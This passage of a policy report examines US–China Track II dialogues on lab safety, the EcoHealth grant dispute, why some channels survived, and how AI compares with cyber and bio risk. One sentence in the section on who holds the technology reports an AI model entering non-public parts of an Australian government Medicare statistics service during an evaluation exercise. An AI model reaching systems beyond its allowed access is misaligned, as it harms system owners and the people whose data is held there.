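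According to the draft plan, the two directors signed a memorandum of understanding after the January 2018 meeting. But in a 2022 letter to Le Duc, Rep. Roy's office dated the memorandum 20 October 2017. If that date is right, the January meeting cannot have produced the memorandum, although earlier meetings may have helped. Galveston had also been working with China since at least 2013, before the series began.

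The memorandum later embarrassed the Galveston laboratory because it made everything the laboratories exchanged confidential and allowed each to ask the other to "destroy and/or return the secret files", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Wuhan lab had agreement with Texas university over destroying ‘secret files’*. U.S. Right to Know, the campaign group that obtained the text, published it with *Wuhan lab can delete data in ‘explosive’ legal agreement with U.S. lab*. The University of Texas Medical Branch, which runs the Galveston laboratory, later told the group that its agreements with three Chinese laboratories were "poorly drafted" and acknowledged that the clauses on destroying data may have violated Texas law.

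The clause was a strange one for two experts on laboratory safety to sign, because an investigator would need the records more than anything else after an accident. It does not show, however, that anyone destroyed anything.

### The grant for bat-virus research

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people, funded some of the Wuhan institute's research with American public money. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave EcoHealth a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses, with the Wuhan institute as a partner, and renewed it in July 2019.

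The sums were small. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, covered three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth passed on $1.8 million of this to eight organisations in subawards, and Fox News put the Wuhan institute's share at $600,000. GAO, which audits spending for Congress, found that the three Chinese institutions it examined had received just over $2 million from all American sources in seven such subawards between 2014 and 2021.

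Some of the experiments combined parts of different coronaviruses. From 2016 NIH attached a special condition to the grant. If a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop work on it and tell NIH. (Scientists call a tenfold increase "one log", so this became known as the one-log rule.)

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which presents the health department's case for banning EcoHealth from federal funding, is the most detailed official history of what followed. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced the ban, which also covered Daszak, EcoHealth's former president.

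| Date | Step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 April 2020 | NIH ends the grant, five days after telling EcoHealth to stop paying Wuhan | HHS |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH restores the grant but suspends all work under it | HHS |
| 3 August 2021 | EcoHealth files a progress report nearly two years late | HHS |
| 19 August 2022 | NIH permanently ends Wuhan's part of the grant | HHS |
| January 2023 | Auditors disallow $89,171 of EcoHealth's spending | HHS Office of Inspector General |
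| 19 September 2023 | Health department bars the Wuhan institute for ten years | HHS |
| 17 January 2025 | Health department bars EcoHealth and Daszak for five years | House Oversight Committee |

NIH first terminated the grant "for convenience", citing no fault, while it was still reviewing allegations that the virus had come from the Wuhan institute. The inspector general later found that NIH had not followed its own procedures.

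As a condition of the restored grant, NIH required EcoHealth to arrange for an outside team to inspect the Wuhan laboratory and its records. The team was to establish whether staff there had the COVID-19 virus before December 2019. EcoHealth, a New York charity, had little chance of persuading the Chinese state institute to accept this while the two governments were blaming each other for the pandemic.

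EcoHealth's late report then started a dispute over one experiment, in which NIH thought a virus might have exceeded the tenfold limit. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the same experiment the year before, but NIH's experts judged that it was more likely a different one. To settle the matter, NIH asked in November 2021 for the original laboratory notebooks, which were in Wuhan. EcoHealth forwarded the request, but nearly three years later NIH still had not received the notebooks.

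The inspector general found that the Wuhan institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years and stopped after the outbreak. But EcoHealth had left a clause required by US rules out of its contract. The clause would have given EcoHealth and its auditors access to the institute's records.

EcoHealth was banned largely for its own conduct. It said that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the report, but NIH's logs showed no lockout. Both Republicans and Democrats on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic doubted EcoHealth's account, though the Democratic staff also concluded that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic. NIH was also at fault because it took almost two years to ask where the report was.

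The Wuhan institute is banned from receiving US funding until September 2033. In July 2026, the White House also limited funding for dangerous pathogen research, including some research abroad, so a grant like EcoHealth's would now be hard to make even to a Chinese laboratory not suspected of any wrongdoing.

### What happened to the scientists

Le Duc tried to use his friendship with the Wuhan scientists to get answers. On 9 February 2020 he urged Yuan to "aggressively address these rumors", according to TheBlaze, a conservative outlet that quoted his released emails. In an April message published by Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, he wrote to Yuan and to Shi Zhengli, the institute's best-known coronavirus researcher, about questions he thought would not go away. These included where the early coronavirus work had taken place, at what level of containment, and when the institute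 first had the new virus. NIH asked EcoHealth much the same questions less than three months later.

That month Le Duc also sent Shi the comments he had prepared for congressional staff and invited her to make any changes she liked, according to U.S. Right to Know's *U.S. virologist let Wuhan scientists revise his Congressional briefing*. He told her he did not want "to compromise you or your research activities".

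Le Duc's offer was understandable, since Shi would probably have stopped answering a colleague who got her into trouble, and a scientist might reasonably ask her to check the facts. But Congress wanted an independent opinion, and the offer made it look as if the institute under suspicion had been allowed to edit it. In July 2022, Congressman Chip Roy wrote to Le Duc about his "compromising connections" with Wuhan.

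In another case, prosecutors indicted David Morens, a former adviser at NIH's institute for infectious diseases, in April 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic*. They allege that he used private email to hide his efforts to get the EcoHealth grant restored, and that he accepted wine as a reward. He is presumed innocent. NOTUS reported that an unnamed co-conspirator in the indictment appears to be Daszak. Prosecutors had not charged Daszak at that point, and he had started a new research group, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Indictment of Fauci adviser shines new light*.

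The charges against Morens concern hidden records and gifts, and working with Chinese virologists is not a crime. A young American researcher might still conclude that having a Chinese partner is not worth the risk of a subpoena.

The danger to Chinese scientists is harder to document because neither their emails nor the instructions they receive become public. Le Duc evidently thought what he told Congress could hurt Shi. In 2023, China broadened its counter-espionage law, which gave Chinese researchers another reason to be careful about what they send abroad.

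### The video meetings of 2020

The academies kept talking during the first year of the pandemic. They held the third in a series of video meetings on 9 June 2020 and the fourth on 13 and 14 October. U.S. Right to Know has published the organiser's emails and the *Summary of Discussions between NASEM and CAS on COVID-19* (2020).

The American invitees included David Relman, who had asked in 2019 which experiments scientists should never do, and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina. Le Duc and Daszak were also invited.

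Before the June meeting, George Gao, the director of China's disease-control centre, sent questions about American progress on mRNA vaccines, the results of antibody surveys and when the United States expected to have a vaccine. The Americans also had questions. Their organiser assigned a delegate to get an answer to each one, and sent the Chinese side a copy of the list without the delegates' names.

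In October Gao described seven Chinese approaches to a vaccine. Nancy Connell, for the Americans, described the US programme and expected about 100 million doses of mRNA vaccine around the end of the year. Linda Saif, an expert on animal diseases, explained why it had been so hard to make coronavirus vaccines that protect piglets. Some of this was already public, but participants could ask about problems that a press release would leave out, such as how to detect side effects once people in the placebo group had also received the vaccine.

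The topics agreed for October were vaccines, immunity and testing. They did not include the origin of the virus or laboratory safety, even though laboratory safety was in the title of the original series. One likely reason is that the Wuhan Institute of Virology belongs to the Chinese host, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A session on Wuhan would have required the academy to answer for its own laboratory in front of foreigners.

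There seems to be no public record of a later session, although the National Academies still listed the series as in progress in May 2026. The two academies met again for workshops on less sensitive subjects. The National Academies' *China-U.S. Scientific Engagement* (2022) summarises one on biodiversity, and their *China-U.S. Scientific Engagement* (2023) covers another on the health of the planet.

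Some health contacts also survived or resumed. In January 2022, the heads of the two countries' disease-control agencies held their annual meeting for the first time since 2017. Work on the Tianjin guidelines and the talks between NTI and CACDA went ahead. Joint laboratory work on dangerous viruses and talks between the people who ran the laboratories suffered most.

### What official bodies say about the origin

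The virus that caused the pandemic may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a Wuhan market that sold live animals, or it may have escaped from a laboratory by accident. Official bodies disagree about which of these two main explanations is right.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sent ten international scientists to Wuhan in January 2021. They and their Chinese colleagues judged that the virus most likely came from animals, but China controlled which data and places the visitors saw. A later WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information needed to check.

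The Chinese government rejects the laboratory explanation for COVID-19's origin. In *Coronavirus Research in China*, Clarke and Lam quote a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who called on the United States to open its own military laboratory at Fort Detrick and invite experts to look for the origin there.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 in 2021. In June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Her office said that American-funded work in Wuhan was "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak" (ODNI, *Press Releases 2026*, 2026).

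The documents do not establish this. DiResta (2026) reviewed them in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* and found no intelligence assessment that reached that conclusion and no NIH-funded virus that became the COVID-19 virus. She considers both explanations plausible and says that China's obstruction has made the truth harder to find. One released paper does support part of the suspicion. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, concluded in May 2020 that all the conditions for an accidental release existed in Wuhan. That means an accident was possible, but it does not show that one happened.

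An interim report for the Senate health committee found that the pandemic was "more likely than not" the result of a research-related incident, according to ProPublica's *A Secret Language of Chinese Officialdom*. Senators were still releasing documents on the subject in July 2026, according to *Featured Files* (2026) from Sen. Paul's office.

### How much did each cause matter?

The lapsed agreement, the missing flu samples and the staff cuts all came before the dispute over the virus's origin, so the dispute cannot have caused them. It does explain why NIH first terminated the EcoHealth grant in April 2020. The Wuhan lab had not yet refused to provide any notebooks, so that termination was due to the accusations and to political pressure in Washington.

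By August 2022, NIH had permanently ended the Wuhan Institute of Virology's part of the grant because it could not get the records. The institute did not contest the ten-year ban that followed. China's silence was the main cause of this stage of the breakdown, though EcoHealth's faulty contract contributed.

Even if Wuhan had sent the notebooks, the partnership probably would not have survived in its old form, because Congress was already hostile to it. But the notebooks might have settled whether EcoHealth broke the one-log rule, and without them its defenders had little evidence to offer. More patience from NIH in 2020 probably would not have persuaded Wuhan to cooperate either. China had held back the flu samples two years earlier, when nobody was accusing it of causing a pandemic.

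The personal risk to scientists may last longest. Even if the two governments signed a new health agreement, Le Duc's emails would still be public, and American scientists at public universities would still have to assume that a records request could expose anything they write to a Chinese colleague.

### Did the dialogue fail?

When COVID-19 broke out, the academies' series had been bringing Americans together with the people who ran China's BSL-4 laboratories and its disease-control centre for more than four years. The case against the series is that nothing suggests these meetings gave Washington earlier news of the outbreak, and they did not secure access to Wuhan's records.

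Clarke and Lam suggest that contacts of this kind had become too comfortable. They describe a small circle of virologists in China and the West who relied on one another for money, samples and access to journals. They think such a group can become a "mutual echo chamber" about which experiments are necessary and how safe they are. They also report that French experts who had helped to design the Wuhan laboratory lost their place there once it was running. Foreigners may have known less about the laboratory than their many partnerships implied.

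The opposite view is that the academies designed the series to exchange good practice, not to handle a crisis, and that Americans were then punished for taking part in this kind of contact. The academies' stated aims included no duty to report accidents and no right to inspect laboratories. NIH had a legal right to see the records and could withhold money, yet it still could not get the notebooks. The scientists had neither power, so they probably could not have done better.

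This defence is convincing about what the series could do, but less convincing about punishment. Le Duc did suffer for his contacts, but EcoHealth lost its funding mainly because it reported late, supervised badly and gave explanations inconsistent with the logs. Nobody appears to have sanctioned the academies.

The critics are also right that the academies could have asked more. They had set up meetings to discuss laboratory safety with the institutions that ran China's most dangerous laboratories. Yet in October 2020, when the safety of one of those laboratories was disputed worldwide, the agreed topics were vaccines, immunity and testing. The organisers may have raised Wuhan privately, or judged that raising it would end the meetings. If they kept quiet to protect the series, they had a useful conversation about vaccines, but apparently no further sessions followed.

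## Why did some channels outlast political crises?

George Gao, then head of China's disease-control centre, took part in the science academies' 2020 video meetings, a series that seems to have stopped after that year. In July 2021 he joined a video meeting of a US–China healthcare dialogue that was still going in 2025. The two channels overlapped in subject, period and people, yet only one lasted. No single feature explains the difference. The dialogues that survived had hosts on both sides who still wanted to meet and governments that let them, while most other factors thought to help dialogues survive did so only against particular shocks.

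### The healthcare dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations started the healthcare talks in 2017 with Peking University's National School of Development. The committee reports that the teams met in person four times up to June 2019 and by video every July from 2020 to 2022. They resumed meeting in person for the eighth round, in North Carolina in July 2023, and held the ninth in Tianjin in June 2024 and the tenth in New Haven in July 2025. As in the digital-economy talks, each round ends with a consensus document for both governments.

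The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2021) deals with the origin of COVID-19 in a single paragraph. Participants called the search for the origin a complex scientific issue that had become "highly politicized", then turned to what laboratories should do, such as sharing good safety practice and being more open. They avoided discussing what had happened in Wuhan, but went further than the academies, which had left even laboratory safety off their agenda nine months earlier. Peking University was in an easier position than the Chinese Academy of Sciences because it did not own the laboratory under suspicion.

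The participants openly acknowledged in the National Committee's 2022 healthcare agreement that the two countries' joint work on global health had "mostly ceased". They asked both governments to explain which kinds of research threatened national security, so that scientists would know what they could do "without fear of reprisal".

### A dialogue that changed its Chinese host

The National Committee's digital-economy dialogue began in March 2019, during the trade war, and covers some of the subjects the two governments were disputing, including semiconductors and data. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, leads the American team.

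The Chinese host has changed more than once. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations names the Guanchao Cyber Forum as the first partner. The China Institute for Innovation & Development Strategy was the sole Chinese host in November 2021, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, took over in 2022. The National Committee gives no reason for the change.

When the dialogue changed hosts, some of the people who knew how it worked stayed. Hao Yeli, a general who also took part in Harvard's cyber talks, had chaired the Guanchao forum and been a vice-president of the institute. She joined the Green Fund's first delegation and returned in October 2025. A deputy director of the institute also took part in the first round under the new host.

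The teams held that first round by video on 19 December 2022 and 13 February 2023. The second session came nine days after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The teams said in the resulting *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2023) that trust was "at an extremely low point" and urged the governments to re-establish official talks, or at least Track 1.5 ones. They met again in Suzhou in December 2023, in Washington in October 2024 and in Beijing a year later.

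### The nuclear talks and their end

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on the nuclear Track 1.5 talks, according to Roberts. That is roughly $230,000 for each of the 22 meetings.

The talks began with 29 people in Beijing in 2004. From 2009 the Beijing meetings grew to more than 80 people, including serving officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles. The officers first sat in the back row as observers and later gave presentations. The Americans also saw Chinese experts debate in 2008 whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, drop it, or add conditions to it.

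For years, the unofficial talks continued despite political trouble. When China suspended military contacts in 2008 over an American arms sale to Taiwan, it postponed the next official nuclear seminar, and the official series never resumed. The unofficial talks then had their best period. Santoro recalls that arms sales sometimes made the atmosphere tense but never stopped the substantive work.

In 2018, however, the Chinese side postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head. The parallel meetings in Hawaii continued until June 2019. The Pentagon agency then withdrew its support and, in early 2020, formally ended both series. According to Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who contributed to Roberts's volume, the Americans gave three reasons: the Chinese organiser had not responded adequately to repeated calls for another Beijing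 round, fewer senior Chinese were taking part, and the growth and secrecy of China's arsenal required official talks, which the unofficial ones had failed to bring about.

Roberts, a former Pentagon official, adds that Washington ended the series partly for a tactical reason. It had threatened to do so if China kept refusing official talks, and felt it had to carry out the threat. This put pressure on the wrong people, since by Roberts's account the Chinese experts had apparently all advised their leaders to accept official talks, and the Communist Party had rejected the advice.

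The experts held a few online meetings during the pandemic, but they did not discuss nuclear weapons in detail again until March 2024, when Santoro brought about half a dozen Americans to a Shanghai hotel for two days. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part, according to *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

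### How nine channels fared

In the table below, "ended" means no later meeting is on public record, and a dash means the channel was not running at the time.

| Channel | 2014 indictment | Trade war, from 2018 | Pandemic | Breaks of 2022–2023 | Tariffs and US funding cuts, 2025 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS–CICIR, cyber | Paused | Ended (last met November 2017) | – | – | – | Harold and colleagues; Segal |
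| EastWest–Internet Society of China, spam and hacking | Ended (last report 2013) | – | – | – | – | EastWest Institute |
| Nuclear Track 1.5 | Continued | Beijing meetings paused, then both series ended | A few online meetings | Paused until March 2024 | Unclear | Roberts; Dawn |
| National Academies, laboratory safety | – | Continued | Moved online, then ended | – | – | National Academies |
| Harvard–China Institute for International Strategic Studies, cyber | – | Ended (last met April 2019) | – | – | – | Belfer Center |
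| Johns Hopkins–Tianjin, biosecurity | – | Continued | Moved online and finished its guidelines | – | – | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| National Committee, healthcare | – | Continued | Moved online | Continued, in person from July 2023 | Continued | National Committee |
| National Committee, digital economy | – | Continued | Moved online | Continued, in person from December 2023 | Continued | National Committee |
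| NTI–CACDA, biosecurity | – | – | – | – | Continued | NTI |

Only three of the nine channels are known to have met in 2025, and one of those began only in 2024. The nuclear dialogue may also have met in 2025. Santoro discussed it in Tokyo in January 2026, according to JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), but the public notice gives no date for a recent session.

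Tariffs did not interrupt the talks between CSIS and CICIR, because the two last met before the trade war began, although worsening relations may have kept the talks from resuming. The 2014 indictment did not interrupt them either, because they had stopped a year earlier.

### Does private money protect a dialogue?

Dialogues can last for many years on government money. Pentagon money supported the nuclear talks for 15 years, and the State Department sponsored another arms-control conference with China from 1998 to 2016. The end of the nuclear talks suggests that a dialogue is safer without government money, but financial trouble also helped close the EastWest Institute, a non-governmental body.

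A channel can also lose its funding because it is already weakening. The nuclear talks lost theirs after China had begun sending less senior people, and a private foundation might have lost interest for the same reason. The American funding cuts of 2025 are a weaker test than they might seem, because the channel in the table that most clearly depended on US government money had already lost it in 2019.

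### Do the same people need to stay in charge?

The American teams in the two National Committee dialogues have been very stable. Blair was still leading his team in October 2025, and Mark McClellan, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has led the healthcare team since 2017.

The chair has mattered less on the Chinese side. Liu Qian, a former vice-minister of health, led the healthcare delegation in 2021, Gao led it in 2022, and Liu Qian was leading it again by 2024. The National Committee's 2025 healthcare agreement names a third person, Gu Dongfeng, as Chinese co-chair. The economist Gordon Liu was the Chinese organiser throughout, and an organiser who keeps finding dates, rooms and participants may matter more than a permanent chair.

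Stable leadership did not keep other channels going. Rauscher and Zhou led both EastWest projects, and the nuclear talks brought together much the same people for years.

### Is a harmless subject safer?

Several dialogues on contentious subjects have lasted, including those of the digital-economy teams, who discuss export controls, although healthcare seems to be the best evidence for choosing a subject that avoids blame. An economic dialogue that began in 2010 held its 30th round in April 2026, according to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). That is about two rounds a year, so it cannot have stopped for long during the trade war. It met in New York in July 2025, according to the Dishui Lake Advanced Finance Institute's *2025 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Is Successfully Held*.

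The strongest counterexample is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' annual dialogue on strategic security. The committee reports that the 15th meeting, in Guizhou in October 2025, covered Taiwan, the South China Sea and cybersecurity. The Chinese host, the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies, had also hosted the Beijing nuclear talks, which ended while this dialogue continued.

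An uncontroversial subject can also become contentious. Laboratory safety was a cooperative, technical matter in 2019, but a year later it was at the centre of an international dispute. Disputes in one area can disrupt talks in another, as when sanctions stopped the 2018 nuclear meeting. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), describing the academy's Track II talks on nuclear weapons, warns that economic tensions can erode communication and make nuclear negotiation harder.

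### How much official approval does a channel need?

Official tolerance is the best-supported explanation, but it can easily become circular. If we infer that governments tolerated a dialogue from the fact that it survived, no case could prove us wrong. We need separate evidence of what officials wanted.

No channel in the table is known to have met against the wishes of either government. After the Guizhou meeting, China's executive vice foreign minister and other senior officials received the American delegates in Beijing. The Chinese organisers of the nuclear talks, by contrast, found it increasingly hard to get permission to hold a meeting there. The American authorities could also make meetings difficult by cancelling visas or questioning visitors at airports.

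Government tolerance alone does not keep a dialogue going, and close official involvement can be a weakness. Officials from both countries attended the CSIS–CICIR sessions, but the sessions still lapsed. The Pentagon's support brought important people to the nuclear talks, but it also gave Washington something to withdraw when it wanted to put pressure on Beijing. By contrast, neither government had much to gain by closing the healthcare dialogue.

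### Publicity and video meetings

Participants usually want their conversations kept private, but a dialogue does not have to hide its existence. The National Committee publishes its consensus documents with the names of everyone who attended. When the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a Track 1.5 dialogue in August 2026, Global Times covered it, and People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reported that the participants wanted more cooperation on healthcare and AI. The nuclear talks, which ended, were much more discreet and issued only brief agreed news releases and summaries.

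Video removed the need to travel, but participants still needed a reason to talk and permission to do so. It was essential to both National Committee dialogues while travel was impossible, and it helped Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University finish their guidelines. The academies' laboratory-safety series moved online but did not survive. The nuclear experts could also meet by video, and a dozen from each country did so for a two-day workshop in September 2020, but such meetings were rare.

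### The channels nobody remembers

Any comparison like this favours dialogues that survived, because they are easier to find. The National Committee numbers its rounds and celebrates the tenth, but hosts seldom announce that a partner has stopped replying. The Harvard group planned to meet in Shanghai in August 2019, and there is no public sign of whether it did. Yao writes that the two countries had official or unofficial dialogues on "almost every issue" before relations worsened at the end of 2017. Most of those are not in the table, so its three survivors out of nine do not show how often such dialogues last.

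Observers can also wrongly conclude that a channel has ended, because some channels continue without publicity. The Shanghai nuclear meeting became public only three months after it took place, so an outsider counting nuclear dialogues in April 2024 would have recorded this one as ended.

The missing cases weaken some conclusions more than others. The Guizhou dialogue shows that a channel on a sensitive subject can survive, even if many others have disappeared. But it may be one of very few that lasted, and if so, choosing a safer subject would still be good advice.

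### Do dialogues survive because they threaten nobody?

A government has little reason to stop a meeting that it can ignore, and the healthcare dialogue's repeated requests suggest that this is partly why it lasted. In 2021 and again in 2022, participants asked the US and Chinese medicines regulators to restore ties and post staff in each other's countries. In the National Committee's 2024 healthcare agreement, they reported that exchanges between regulators had fallen steeply during the pandemic and had not recovered. In 2025 they asked for an FDA liaison office in China and repeated, word for word, their 2024 recommendation on sharing good practice for AI in health.

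The digital-economy dialogue is harder to describe as harmless. In the 2023 agreement, which went to both governments, the American side said that China should consider changing its security laws so that companies could refuse to help its intelligence agencies. Both teams proposed a trial in which a few Chinese users could buy advanced chips for civilian work if they accepted strict checks. The October 2025 round produced the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), in which the teams asked both countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure or AI data centres. The RAND researchers had suggested something similar in Beijing ten years earlier.

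Still, a bold proposal threatens nobody if no official has to answer it. According to the same document, Track II talks are often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on these subjects. The people who run such talks are partly praising themselves here, but they are also admitting that the governments had not taken up the conversation.

### Is it worth keeping a channel open just in case?

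A dialogue with no visible influence may still be worth its cost if official talks reopen, because the governments would then have experts who know each other, share a vocabulary and understand the old arguments. Roberts says the nuclear talks helped newly appointed American officials learn the subject quickly. The talks also cost little compared with defence spending.

The Pentagon objected that a standing channel can make official talks less likely, because China could hear American views and explain its own without having to negotiate. Chinese participants replied that the Americans were letting an unrealistic hope of official talks spoil a useful channel.

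Later events don't fully support either side. Neither fifteen years of unofficial meetings nor the decision to end them produced lasting official talks. The two governments held one official round on nuclear arms in November 2023, when no regular unofficial series was running, and the talks soon stalled. In May 2024 a senior American official told Congress that China had not responded to the proposals made in that round for reducing nuclear risks.

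The stronger argument for a standing channel is that it lets each side ask about surprises sooner. Santoro points out that evidence of a rapid Chinese nuclear build-up emerged during the pandemic, when the experts were hardly meeting. When the Americans could finally ask about it in Shanghai, the Chinese delegates said that nothing had changed and that the Americans were exaggerating, and they would not discuss details. The Americans might have got the same answer at an earlier meeting, but they would have had more chances to press for a better one.

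## How far does AI resemble cyber and biological risk as a subject for talks?

AI has some of the features that make cybersecurity and biosecurity hardest to discuss. The two countries' commercial rivalry complicates talks on AI, as it does talks on hacking, and outsiders may be unable to find out what went wrong after an accident, as with a laboratory accident. AI also changes faster than either field. But Americans and Chinese can discuss its misuse by terrorists or criminals about as easily as the misuse of biology, and by late 2026 they were doing so both officially and unofficially.

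### The unofficial talks

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University covers AI and national security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part, dates their work together from October 2019. In 2026 Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, described the dialogue together on stage at a UN conference in Geneva. Ryan Hass, a former US official who has also taken part, told Brookings that progress was "very jagged". He said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then one would be much more productive. If he is right, a funder who judges such a dialogue by two or three meetings may end it too early.

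A second group has discussed AI since about 2018 and met in Thailand in May 2024. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the group was then working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other until they wrote their definitions down. Where the Americans said "system", for example, the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

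The group then turned to how armed forces should test AI. An American participant recalled a tense discussion of acceptable error rates, in which a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The American thought the official might have been joking. If he was a serving official, the group was closer to Track 1.5 than its members' label suggests.

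The American side met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the results of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track II talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. His claim is plausible, but he was judging the value of his own kind of work, and AI was prominent enough by 2023 that officials might have raised it anyway.

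### The official talks

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, at about the same time as the Thailand meeting. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said the diplomats had not prepared properly, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve. The Biden administration did not hold another.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Zhang, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade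 consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At the meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents.

Five days later the White House published the results of Xi's visit to Washington. They included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

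The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry kept calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Did the November round take place?

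It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the healthcare and digital-economy dialogues. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the plans did not include this. A week later the governments still had not announced a date for the round.

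Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination on the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

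Neither account includes a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' meeting may have been intended as the November round, since The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described the plan as a "Shenzhen dialogue". Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion on 23 November about how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the incident channel forward. If officials held a separate round, its results do not seem to be public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

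### How the three subjects compare

The table gives a rough comparison of the three subjects. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Property | Cyber | Biology | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the technology | Intelligence services, armed forces, companies | Universities, state laboratories, DNA suppliers | Mostly companies |
| Can outsiders work out the cause of an incident? | Often, but China disputes the evidence | Rarely without the laboratory's records | Not easily, even when they know whose system it was |
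| Can anyone verify promises? | Partly, by counting intrusions | Hardly, for military laboratories | Hardly, for software and procedures |
| Can the two sides share safety knowledge? | Yes on spam, much less on state hacking | Often | Yes on general methods, less on details |
| Speed of change | Fast | Slower | Very fast |
| Commercial rivalry | At the centre of the dispute | Limited | At the centre of the dispute |

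### Who holds the technology?

Edelman argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies developed it, with a lot of help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. He points out that "intergovernmental" in UN language generally means companies are not invited. Talks between officials alone would therefore leave out the people who build and test the most advanced models.

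According to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service on Medicare in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a similar exercise affected a Chinese system, the US government could use the new channel to warn Beijing only after the company had noticed and reported the problem.

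Companies also mattered in the work on spam, so the EastWest Institute brought in engineers from Google, Tencent and other firms. Governments have more direct control over biological research because they fund much of it. The White House could stop some dangerous pathogen research in July 2026 by withdrawing federal money, but an AI company that relies on money from investors and customers would be much less affected by such a cut.

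### Can outsiders tell what happened?

The Thailand group worked through a scenario about two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits a plane and kills the other's pilot, and the country that owns the weapon says the algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly concluded that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the one between the US and China. That country could prove its claim only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and on making the system open to examination.

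Participants in the CSIS–CICIR talks argued about who had carried out an attack, whereas in this scenario everybody knows whose weapon it was but not whether anyone meant to fire it. This is closer to the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, in which the crucial evidence, if there is any, is inside an institution that foreigners cannot inspect.

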